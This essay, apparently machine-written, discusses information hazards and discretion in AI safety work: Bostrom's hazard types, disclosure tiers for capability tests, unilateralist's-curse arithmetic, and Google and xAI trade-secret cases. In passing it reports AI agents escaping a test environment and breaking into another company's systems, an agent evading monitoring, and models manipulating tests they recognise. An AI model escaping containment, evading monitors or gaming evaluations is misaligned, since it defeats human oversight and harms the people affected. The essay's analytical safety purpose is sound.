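# Discretion with hazardous and confidential information as a requirement for sensitive AI work

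## Information hazards and the sensitive knowledge AI safety staff handle

AI safety aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways past companies' safeguards, study what happens inside models, and advise companies and governments on what they find. Some of what they learn could do harm if it spread, such as a method for making models more powerful or the details of a security flaw. They also learn things that their employers keep secret for commercial reasons. Discretion in this work is the ability to recognise sensitive information, judge who should have it, keep it from others, and report it when that is right. Staff can fail at it by not telling the authorities about a danger they needed to know about, as well as by telling friends. Whether employers should require discretion depends in part on what staff come to know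 and how much damage its spread could do.

More outsiders are now entering this position. Until recently, independent evaluators mostly tested AI models through external interfaces. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which evaluators work inside a company, with much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of the system that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days on site at OpenAI, after AI agents there had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting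 embedded evaluators.

### What makes information hazardous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He left out false information because the ways it does harm are mostly obvious. He catalogued these hazards without trying to assess how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not settle whether anyone should keep quiet about it.

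Four of the types in the catalogue matter for AI safety work. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Demonstrating that something is possible can also raise the chance that others will replicate it. If an AI company announces that a new approach to training has worked, its rivals learn which line of research to fund, even if the announcement doesn't describe the method.

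Attention hazards are easier to miss, because they can arise from facts that anyone could look up. Someone who wants to do harm has to search among countless methods, and drawing attention to the most potent ones shortens that search. Bostrom noted that when people who work on defence focus their discussions more closely on the greatest vulnerabilities, their conclusions may also become more useful to an adversary. A template hazard, finally, comes from an example that others can copy. If a firm's processes or organisational structure give it an advantage, a competitor who sees them at work might imitate them without obtaining a document, and a visitor to an AI laboratory can learn a good deal in this way.

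*What are information hazards?* (2020), a post by the research group Convergence Analysis, tries to correct the most common misunderstandings of the term. Information hazards include knowledge that could harm anyone, not only the person who has it, and the cases of most concern are those in which other people suffer. A hazard is a risk, judged on what people know at the time, rather than a certain harm. Information can pose a real risk and still be worth sharing because the benefits are larger. The post warns against applying the label to all biological research, which would make the term useless for identifying the findings that need care.

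### Hazardous, confidential and classified

In everyday use, "sensitive" covers information that could endanger the public, information that an employer or contract restricts, and information that a state has classified. These categories often overlap, but each can occur without the others.

Information can be dangerous without being secret. A piece in a digest by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, points out that scientists have openly published the genomes of pandemic influenza viruses. No contract stops anyone from repeating them. By contrast, an employee who reveals the launch date of a new AI product may lose their job, even though the disclosure endangers nobody outside the company.

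The most prominent incident in the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* is WikiLeaks' online release of more than 600,000 Defense Department documents. Anyone could read the documents, but they remained classified because, under President Barack Obama's 2009 *Executive Order 13526*, a leak did not automatically declassify information. The order also left much dangerous information outside the classification system. Officials could classify only information that the United States government owned, produced or controlled, and they could not classify basic scientific research that had no clear relation to national security. A university biologist could make an alarming discovery that no state had classified and no employer had restricted.

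Some company information is harder to classify. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) discusses how much computing power a company gives to its own AI research. Rivals who saw a sudden increase might speed up in response, and the resulting race could harm people outside both companies, even though the figure looks like an ordinary business fact. The paper also notes that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress test results that point to inadequate safeguards. The company would want to stay silent to protect its reputation, but the public has an interest in knowing about the weakness, though perhaps not exactly how to exploit it.

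Legislators have begun to distinguish between these reasons for secrecy. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish documents about how they manage catastrophic risks, but lets them redact passages to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as the underlying concern allows, they must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it. They must also keep the full text for five years. A person who declines to answer a question would likewise benefit from privately identifying the reason, because it determines who, if anyone, can permit an answer. An employer can release its staff from a promise to keep a launch date confidential, but its permission does not make a dangerous method safe to publish, and it cannot declassify a state's documents.

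### The kinds of knowledge met in AI safety work

The table lists four kinds of sensitive knowledge that come up repeatedly, who encounters each, and what happens if it leaks. The last two columns are rough guides based on reasoning about how each kind of knowledge works.

| Kind of knowledge | Who meets it | Who could misuse it | How fast it loses its sensitivity | Whether the harm can be repaired |
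|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability insights | Alignment and interpretability researchers; evaluators who try to draw the best performance out of a model | Rival developers, including well-meaning ones; states | When others find the same thing, which is hard to predict | Hardly: nobody can unlearn a method |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests in biology | Evaluators, biologists who advise them, government institutes, authors of safety reports | People who want to cause mass harm | A weakness in one model: once the developer fixes it. A description of a threat: slowly, if at all | In part: a company can strengthen a model, but cannot recall an idea |
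| Unpatched software flaws and ways past model safeguards | Security engineers, testers who attack models, embedded evaluators | Criminals, states, users who want forbidden help | Quickly, once a fix is in place | Often for the flaw, but not for attacks that came before the fix |
| Company secrets | Employees, contractors, embedded evaluators | Competitors, states | Unreleased results: on release. Designs and methods: as rivals catch up | In part: a court may compensate the company, but the rival keeps the knowledge |

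Capability insights are the least obvious of these because they turn up in safety research, such as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and interpretability research, which studies their inner workings. A researcher who finds out why a model fails at some task may be close to knowing how to make it succeed. Testing raises the same difficulty because evaluators have to draw out a model's full ability to find out whether it could do something dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to testing for them, could be sensitive to share.

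Experts disagree about how to treat these methods. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, published an *Issue Brief* with guidance on reporting biology tests. The *Issue Brief* lists details of "model enhancements", such as extra training or added software tools, among the things to share only with trusted experts. It also notes that many experts wanted these details published, since other researchers need them to reproduce a result. The suggested compromise is to publish something more abstract, such as the number of hours testers spent improving the model.

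It is uncertain how long a capability insight stays valuable to a rival. Writing about military research, Bostrom suggested that weapons might come in generations, and that a country might be unable to keep secrets that put it more than about one generation ahead of its enemy. He also suggested that secrets might leak faster as the lead grows, but gave no data for either idea. If something similar holds for AI, a researcher who keeps quiet about an insight delays rivals' access to it, and the benefit depends on what others do with the extra time.

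With biology tests, the usual question is which parts to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for the reports that accompany new models, describes how leading AI companies and government AI institutes regularly include the results of dangerous-capability tests in them. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance normally allows the research question, general method and main findings to be made public. It limits fully worked-out descriptions of a threat to trusted networks, and specific weaknesses of a model to parties that can act on them or need them for a decision.

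Sorting information into tiers takes judgment, because the right tier can depend on a test's result. Some experts want more transparency when a test shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since the evaluators then have less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Each choice makes sense on its own, but if a company usually reports its tests in full, an attentive reader can infer from a sudden lack of detail that something went wrong. Bostrom similarly noted that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

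Caution with hazardous information also limits what is known about the risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that researchers who study how much AI helps with weapons development risk violating national security laws or treaties, so they often measure help with similar but harmless procedures instead. Much of the relevant data is also classified. According to the report, the resulting lack of evidence adds to the already substantial uncertainty about how large the biological and chemical risks are.

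Unpatched flaws, unlike the other kinds of sensitive information, are often sensitive only for a limited time. They include ordinary software bugs and "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The Frontier Model Forum recommends sharing details of how to exploit a particular model privately with those who need them, such as its developer, and waiting to share them more widely until the developer has fixed the problem or a set period, such as twelve months, has passed. Those who need the details may include competitors. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* explains that its member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. An employee who hid a jailbreak from every rival company out of loyalty could leave those companies' users exposed to it. Some copies of a model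 may also remain vulnerable after a fix, because a company can update a model on its own servers but not the copies other people have already downloaded.

Company secrets are probably the sensitive information that most staff handle most often. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) groups the non-public information that evaluators might receive into training data, how a company configures a model for use, internal test results, and safety measures. Access to each makes their tests more accurate but increases what they could leak. Charnock and colleagues add that embedded evaluators will also learn things by accident. They might overhear a conversation or see a system outside the scope of their review, and employees may confide worries that they have never raised with management. Evaluators absorb both explicit information, such as a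 research strategy, and tacit knowledge, such as how engineers improve an agent's performance, which a search of someone's bag or laptop will not find.

Charnock and colleagues propose, among other measures, a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They point to American banking law, which bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from accepting paid work from institutions they have supervised. The comparison is loose, since that rule covers jobs at the supervised bank rather than at its rivals, and it gives no reason to think a year is long enough for knowledge of an AI company to become outdated. They argue more convincingly that, with strong enough restrictions, an outside evaluator could pose less risk to a company's secrets than its own employees, who may be free to move directly to a competitor. Any case for requiring discretion therefore applies to employees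 as much as to outside evaluators.

A single finding can also combine several kinds of sensitive information. Suppose an embedded evaluator finds a way for an AI agent to avoid the company's monitoring. The finding is an unpatched flaw, it reveals how a confidential system works, and if the company refuses to fix the flaw, the public may need someone in authority to know about it. The evaluator can't decide what to do by following a single rule about secrecy.

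### The parts of discretion

Handling such a finding well requires recognising that it is sensitive, judging who should have it, withholding it from others, escalating it when necessary, and admitting a mistake. A person may be able to do some of these things but not others.

Staff must recognise hazardous information before they can protect it, and even a trustworthy person can easily fail to do so. Bostrom thought that people overlook information hazards because they are subtler than physical dangers. An interpretability researcher who would never repeat a secret may publish a shortcut for training stronger models because they see it only as a safety result. Facts that are harmless on their own can also be hazardous together, and someone who checks each one separately will miss this. Under Obama's order, officials could classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together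 they revealed a new and damaging connection. Staff can also see hazards where there are none. A person who sees one in every biology paper will withhold much harmless work and be of little help to colleagues who need to know which papers matter.

Once information is known to be sensitive, its holder has to judge what to do about it. One method in Nonlinear's digest starts with potency, meaning how large an effect the information could have. If the potency is high, the holder then considers how rare the information is, meaning how many others already know it or soon will. Controlling information makes most sense when it is both potent and rare. If it is potent but already common, the method favours controlling what people do with it. The digest also lists options between silence and publication, such as sharing only part of the information, telling only some people, or waiting. Experts are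 prone to mistakenly assume that what they know is widely known. Deciding alone is another error, because when several well-meaning people can each release something, the most optimistic of them decides for all. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse.

Institutions also differ in whether they share or withhold information by default. Under the 2009 order, officials had to leave information unclassified if they had significant doubt about the need to classify it. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, information is shared more widely only when there is high confidence that this will not create a hazard. Both defaults have a rationale. Governments have used secrecy to hide their mistakes, which the order expressly forbade, and a company cannot take back a dangerous finding once it has published it. Someone who judged well in one setting could therefore judge badly in another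 by keeping the same habits.

Organisations can relieve staff of some of this responsibility. Under the order, a government employee or contractor without classification authority who produced information that seemed to need classification had to protect it and promptly pass it to the right agency, which had 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An AI company could likewise expect every researcher to notice possible hazards but leave decisions about them to a few people with the relevant expertise.

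Most people think of discretion mainly as withholding information. This takes self-control in informal conversation, and the obligation may last for years after someone changes jobs. It also takes some skill, because a dramatic refusal to discuss a subject can draw attention to it. People who are very good at withholding information may be bad at escalating problems, because they are used to saying nothing. An evaluator who finds that a safeguard does not work, but tells no one because of a non-disclosure agreement, has put the company's secrecy ahead of the public's safety.

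Escalating a concern well means finding the person who can act on it and telling them enough to do so. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could escalate to a senior employee responsible for safety, the board of directors or another oversight body, or a government agency. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), workshop slides from the American standards institute, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments from the formal report of an incident to a designated authority. Someone who mentions a serious incident at a meeting of experts has shared safety knowledge but has not formally reported the incident.

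The law can make escalation compatible with secrecy. California requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes stronger protections for employees who report AI safety violations. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so an employee can raise a concern without making the details public. Systems of strict secrecy also depend on people who speak up. Under Obama's order, authorised holders of classified information were "encouraged and expected" to challenge a classification they believed to be improper.

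Admitting a slip takes honesty more than reticence, and it may be especially hard for a careful person, whose reputation for care is at stake. How much an early admission helps depends on what leaked. If a tester sends details of an unpatched flaw to the wrong address, a prompt warning gives the developer a chance to fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. If someone exposes a password or a confidential file, the company can revoke access and find out who has seen it. The employer has fewer options if a researcher describes a capability insight to a friend at a rival laboratory, but it can at least ask the friend not to repeat the insight, and it can stop planning as though the secret were safe.

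## The theoretical case for discretion and the case for openness

An employer has reason to care about a person's judgment if that person alone could cause irreversible harm. Disclosure is harder to undo than most mistakes at work. A colleague can catch a bug before it reaches users, and a manager can cancel a bad purchase, but nobody can take knowledge back from the people who have it. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2018) warned that a single well-meaning scientist is enough to irreversibly release a dangerous finding. He left citations out of part of the article to avoid drawing attention to hazardous information.

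People who disclose hazardous information also rarely bear the harm it causes. A researcher who publishes a dangerous method may gain a reputation and a better job, while any harm falls on strangers. Employers can dismiss or sue people who disclose information, but they do so for breaches of confidentiality rather than for danger to the public. A researcher whose employer doesn't object to publication may therefore face no penalty.

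Keeping a secret also requires everyone who knows it to be careful. If one of ten people who know a method describes it to a friend at a rival company, the rival has the method, however careful the other nine were.

### When anyone can publish

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces the unilateralist's curse with an imaginary group of scientists who are working on an HIV vaccine and accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

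In their model, the disclosure has a true value, V, which is positive if publishing would do more good than harm. Nobody knows V. Each person forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If p is the probability that one person mistakes a harmful disclosure for a good one, the probability that at least one of N people publishes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

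Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person publishes only if their error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If ten people decide independently, the probability that none of them publishes is 0.841 to the power of ten, or about 18%, so the probability that at least one does is about 82%. With four people, it is about 50%.

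The outcome in this example depends on the highest of the ten estimates, even though nobody is selfish or biased. People overestimate the value as often as they underestimate it, and the average of the estimates would usually be close to the truth.

This gives an employer a reason to improve everyone's judgment rather than look for one exceptional person. If one of the ten never made a mistake, the chance of publication would fall only from 82% to 79%. If all ten made errors half as large, it would fall to about 21%. Replacing one member of that better group with someone of the original judgment would raise it to about 32%.

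Real cases are harder to judge. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together the mechanism and published it. They believed secrecy kept nuclear policy away from public scrutiny. Bostrom and his co-authors thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether this was a mistake. Their clearest example of a bad outcome doesn't involve secrets. In 1859 a landowner brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia, as many others could have done, and rabbits became the country's most hated pest. The curse follows from its assumptions, but these cases don't show how often it leads to harmful publication.

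### When anyone can leak

People can also leak a secret through carelessness or by breaking a promise. The same formula applies if p is each holder's chance of leaking in a year. The table gives the chance of at least one leak within a year, first if every holder has a 1% chance of leaking, and then if someone with a 20% chance replaces one of them.

| Number of holders | All at 1% | One at 20%, the rest at 1% |
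|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 5% | about 23% |
| 50 | about 39% | about 51% |

The careless holder raises the chance of a leak by 18 percentage points in the circle of five, making a leak almost five times as likely. The increase is 12 points in the circle of fifty, where a leak was already fairly likely. Careful selection therefore matters most in small circles, where one bad choice can account for most of the risk.

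In a large circle, it may be easier to reduce the number of holders than to make each one more discreet. Cutting fifty careful holders to twenty-five lowers the annual risk of a leak from 39% to 22%, and so does halving each holder's chance of leaking. An employer can count people much more easily than it can measure their discretion, which is a good reason for a need-to-know rule. Risk also grows with time as it does with the number of holders, so five careful holders who keep a secret for five years are as likely to leak it as twenty-five who keep it for one.

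The 1% and 20% figures are only illustrations. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, David Robert Grimes (2016) used a similar formula to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay hidden. He estimated the leak rate from three secrets that had come out: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. His estimates ranged from about 4 to 250 in a million per person per year. At the lowest rate, according to a University of Oxford summary, 2,521 people could keep a plot going for five years. His formula gives a 5% chance of exposure in that case.

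Grimes meant these rates as lower bounds. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff as holders of the secret, although far fewer would have known about the programme, and a smaller number would mean a higher rate per person. But he used only secrets that had come out, and including those that are still safe would lower the average. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) later fixed an error in the formula that matters when the number of holders changes. The error does not affect his conclusions, which assumed a constant number.

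A more basic difficulty in applying Grimes's figures to discretion is that insiders exposed all three secrets because they objected to what their organisations were doing. Grimes counted these disclosures as he would have counted accidents. At Tuskegee, the secret lasted about 25 years after doctors had an effective cure, and the low leak rate during that time was a disaster for the men in the study.

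Both calculations also assume that people act independently. Colleagues with the same training and beliefs are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all ten potential publishers made the same error, the chance of publication would fall from 82% to 16%, the same as for one person. If half the variance in each person's error came from a shared source, the chance would be about 54%. Leaks can have common causes too, such as a break-in to a folder that everyone uses, in which case the folder's security matters more than who holds the information.

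Assuming that people leak independently can also understate the risk. Someone who shares a secret with fifty others may feel that it is hardly a secret, so each person's chance of leaking may rise as the circle grows. Spies and journalists also look for the person most likely to talk rather than approaching holders at random. If they can identify that person, screening out the least careful candidate reduces the risk by more than the table indicates.

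### The costs of secrecy

These examples all assume that disclosure is harmful. If publication would do good, a person who keeps quiet deprives others of something useful, and some of them may have needed it to defend themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and public knowledge of them prompts programmers to improve the code. Similar reasoning supports the agreement among leading AI companies to tell one another about vulnerabilities.

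Secrecy achieves less if other people are about to make the same discovery. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell no one, though he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later came to think that he had overestimated the German threat, which had been his reason for breaking his silence.

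A careful holder can matter much less when others are likely to rediscover the idea. Suppose five rival groups each have a 30% chance of finding an idea within a year. The chance that at least one finds it is 83%. If five careful people already hold the idea, the chance that somebody outside the circle has it by the end of the year, through a leak or rediscovery, is 84%. Replacing one of the five with the careless holder from the table raises this to only 87%. Without the rivals, the same replacement raised it from 5% to 23%. So rarity matters as well as potency when an employer decides how much discretion a job needs. The calculation overstates the case for giving up on secrecy, though, because a rival that finds the idea may also keep it secret.

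Secrecy also leaves errors uncorrected. If a company keeps the method of a safety test secret, outside experts cannot point out its flaws, and the company may rely on a flawed test for years. Private review is not always a good substitute. Armstrong (2016) recalls in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that when critics challenged research that made flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own. Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness gives outsiders some view of the projects inside AI laboratories, which they need to hold the laboratories accountable.

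Attempts at secrecy can make information spread further. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Christiano's argument for sharing capability information

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2023) applied many of these points to AI. He had helped to start ARC Evals, the evaluation team that later became METR. He wanted the team to publish more, specifically tests and their results, descriptions of what models do well and badly, and some design details of language model agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task in steps. He accepted that these details might include small improvements on the best existing designs, because such improvements are hard to separate from the test results.

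The benefit, in Christiano's view, is that fewer people are taken by surprise. A developer that underestimates its own model will spend too little on security. It may also wrongly believe that the model cannot tell a test from real use, and so trust a test that the model could manipulate. Governments are likely to act later if they don't know what AI systems can do. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by "tens of percent".

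The main drawback is that the same information may speed up AI development, by attracting investment or giving researchers ideas. Christiano expected this effect to be fairly small. The people pushing hardest for progress already have a good sense of what models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Researchers also tend to find useful ideas anyway. People independently discovered "chain of thought", the technique of having a model write out its reasoning, several times within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

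He also argued that speeding up progress today uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later, so some of the lost time is regained. He guessed that each day of acceleration now would slow later progress by half a day. An extra day later, when AI systems are powerful and more people are studying their risks, might be twice as valuable as a day now. On those numbers the gain and the loss cancel out, although he still thought that extra investment was probably somewhat harmful. Overall, he made what he called a "wild" guess that the benefits of sharing capability information were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

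Christiano did not measure any of these quantities, and he said that the post was not a complete or convincing argument. Chain of thought is good evidence that some ideas are easy to find, but it is one example, and a harder idea might stay hidden for much longer. He also claimed that language model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because they work through steps that people can understand. This claim looks weaker since OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. But someone can reject it and still agree that society needs to know what AI systems can do.

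His argument is much stronger for test results than for new training methods. A government or a rival's security team can learn about a danger from a test result, but they learn little about it from a training method, which also directly helps a competitor. His argument therefore gives an evaluator a reason to publish more, but it doesn't give one to an alignment researcher who stumbles on a capability insight.

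Christiano's most general point is that neither publishing nor withholding information is safe by default. If he is right that limiting public understanding could itself be catastrophic, withholding information needs as much justification as publishing it. This challenges the policy of secrecy by default, which the AI safety organisations MIRI and Conjecture have practised in different forms.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

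Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to compare how much a particular publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. A group with very little skill cannot apply a new method, and a very capable group may discover it alone. Publication therefore helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone" between these levels of skill.

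Who benefits from a publication depends on what the researcher publishes. A deep scientific insight helps strong groups that could apply it but would not have thought of it. Working code helps weaker groups that could not write it from the paper. The weights of a trained model, the numbers that training produces, help people who cannot afford to train one. A researcher who publishes a paper but keeps back the code has therefore hindered amateurs, but may have done little to hinder a state or a well-funded rival.

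Defenders gain from disclosure if an effective defence exists and they can implement it at a reasonable cost. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps its reader make a nuclear weapon, but not build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe feared that many uses of AI would also favour attackers, because they exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. People often identify one another by voice, and developers cannot patch that habit as they would a software flaw.

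Tools that detect misuse can help, but attackers can also use them to evade detection. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, partly to learn how to detect such articles. When they used their detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that passed were harder to detect than unfiltered ones. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

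In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They wrote mostly about text and speech generators, and they left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress. A finding could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing. Researchers can also choose how to disclose a finding. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

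Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in the field could use it. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right when only a few laboratories could make the discovery and each might hold back if the others did. It is less convincing for an idea like chain of thought, which people outside the leading companies can find by experimenting, because no agreement among researchers would bind all of those people. Shevlane and Dafoe do, however, take into account what attackers could discover for themselves.

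### Consulting, deferring and voting

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group no longer acts too often. One way to do this is to let one member decide or to hold a vote. The next table applies different rules to the earlier group of ten, with the same independent errors, for a disclosure worth −1 and for one worth +1.

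| Who decides | Chance of publishing a harmful finding (−1) | Chance of publishing a beneficial finding (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 82% | almost 100% |
| One chosen person | 16% | 84% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.2% | 99% |
| Anyone may veto publication | almost 0% | 18% |

The vote does very well here because ten independent errors tend to cancel out. It would do worse if the ten shared a misconception, so people should form their own opinions before they hear the group's. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Deference can also damage the research itself. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) models several people who search for one right answer, each with a clue that may point to it. Unlike a decision about publication, a search needs only one person to be right. If everyone follows the most popular clue, they can therefore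 never do better than if each follows their own, and they often do worse.

The last row of the table shows the curse in reverse. When any member can block publication, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the group loses 82% of the disclosures worth making. An AI company has some of this problem when the research lead, the lawyers, the security team and the press office can each stop a paper, even if they all mean well.

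Consultation is harder to arrange than it appears from the table, because the people consulted have to learn something about the secret. If five careful holders ask five equally careful colleagues for advice, the chance of a leak within a year rises from about 5% to almost 10%. Consultation may still be worth the added risk, and a holder can sometimes describe the problem without revealing the dangerous part.

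People who cannot talk to one another can instead require a higher estimate of a disclosure's value before they publish it. If possible disclosures have values spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four people should publish only if their estimate is above 1. This reduces the chance that anyone publishes a disclosure worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while the chance for one worth +1 is still 94%. But a person who is alone in noticing the finding, and wrongly believes that three others have noticed it too, can be too cautious under this rule, publishing a disclosure worth +1 only 50% of the time instead of 84%.

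The best-known objection to the principle concerns Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to them presumably opposed publication, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders. The second reply makes Ellsberg's leak easier to justify, but it also lets a would-be leaker choose voters who would agree.

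A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes the objection further and argues that a general rule against acting alone would mostly hold back useful work, because loyalty, the wish to conform and the fear of punishment already make people hesitate. Bostrom and his co-authors accept that their principle would do harm in a group that was already too reluctant to act. People in AI companies are probably too ready to act in some cases and too reluctant in others. Researchers gain credit by publishing, which may make them too ready to release a method, while employees who fear for their jobs may be too slow to reveal a danger. Colleagues who own shares in the company also have a financial reason to prefer silence, so a vote among them is weak evidence about the public interest.

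Whether later checks can catch a mistake also matters. In Armstrong's example, a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might have side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist to find such problems. He thought the curse was most serious for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI would involve all three.

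His example suggests a different standard for reporting a danger than for publishing it. A regulator who receives a mistaken safety report can investigate and drop the matter after losing some time, but nobody can correct the error in the same way if an employee mistakenly publishes a way to exploit the problem. A company could reasonably require several people to approve publication of a hazardous finding while allowing any one of them to report it to an authority that can keep it confidential.

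## Leaks, thefts and accidental exposures at frontier AI companies

The formula for the chance of a leak treats theft, careless remarks and principled disclosures alike. An employer needs to tell them apart, because choosing discreet staff should reduce careless remarks but may do nothing to stop a thief. Frontier AI companies have had incidents of several kinds since 2022. Court papers, company statements and news reports describe some of them in detail, but this record includes only incidents that someone detected and made public.

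### Theft and espionage

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is the only person in these incidents whom a jury has convicted. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains large AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During that time, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and started founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

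Prosecutors said Ding hid the copying by pasting material into a note-taking application and converting the notes to PDF files. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that Google learned of some of the uploads in December 2023, about nineteen months after they began. Ding told an internal investigator that he had saved the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned he had presented his company to investors in China, and the FBI obtained warrants to search his house and account.

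In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions but upheld the other seven. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. Ding is appealing. The US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

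In the August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The engineer copied files for about a year before anyone stopped him, even though he did not hide his tracks especially well.

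More discretion would not have prevented this. Ding disguised the files, so he presumably knew they were sensitive and that Google would object. He might have done very well on a test of identifying confidential documents and who should see them. Google needed him to be loyal or, failing that, needed a system that noticed the first uploads. Other people's willingness to report could have helped a little. Prosecutors said that someone else at the company used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office, and anyone asked to do this has good reason to tell the security team.

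xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes similar accusations against Xuechen Li, one of its first twenty or so engineers. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) states that Li helped to develop and train its Grok models and had access to components across all of its technology. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied trade secrets from his work laptop to storage that he controlled. On the same day he received $2.2 million from a sale of xAI shares, two days after receiving $4.7 million from another. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI also alleges that he deleted logs, and renamed and compressed files, to hide what he had done.

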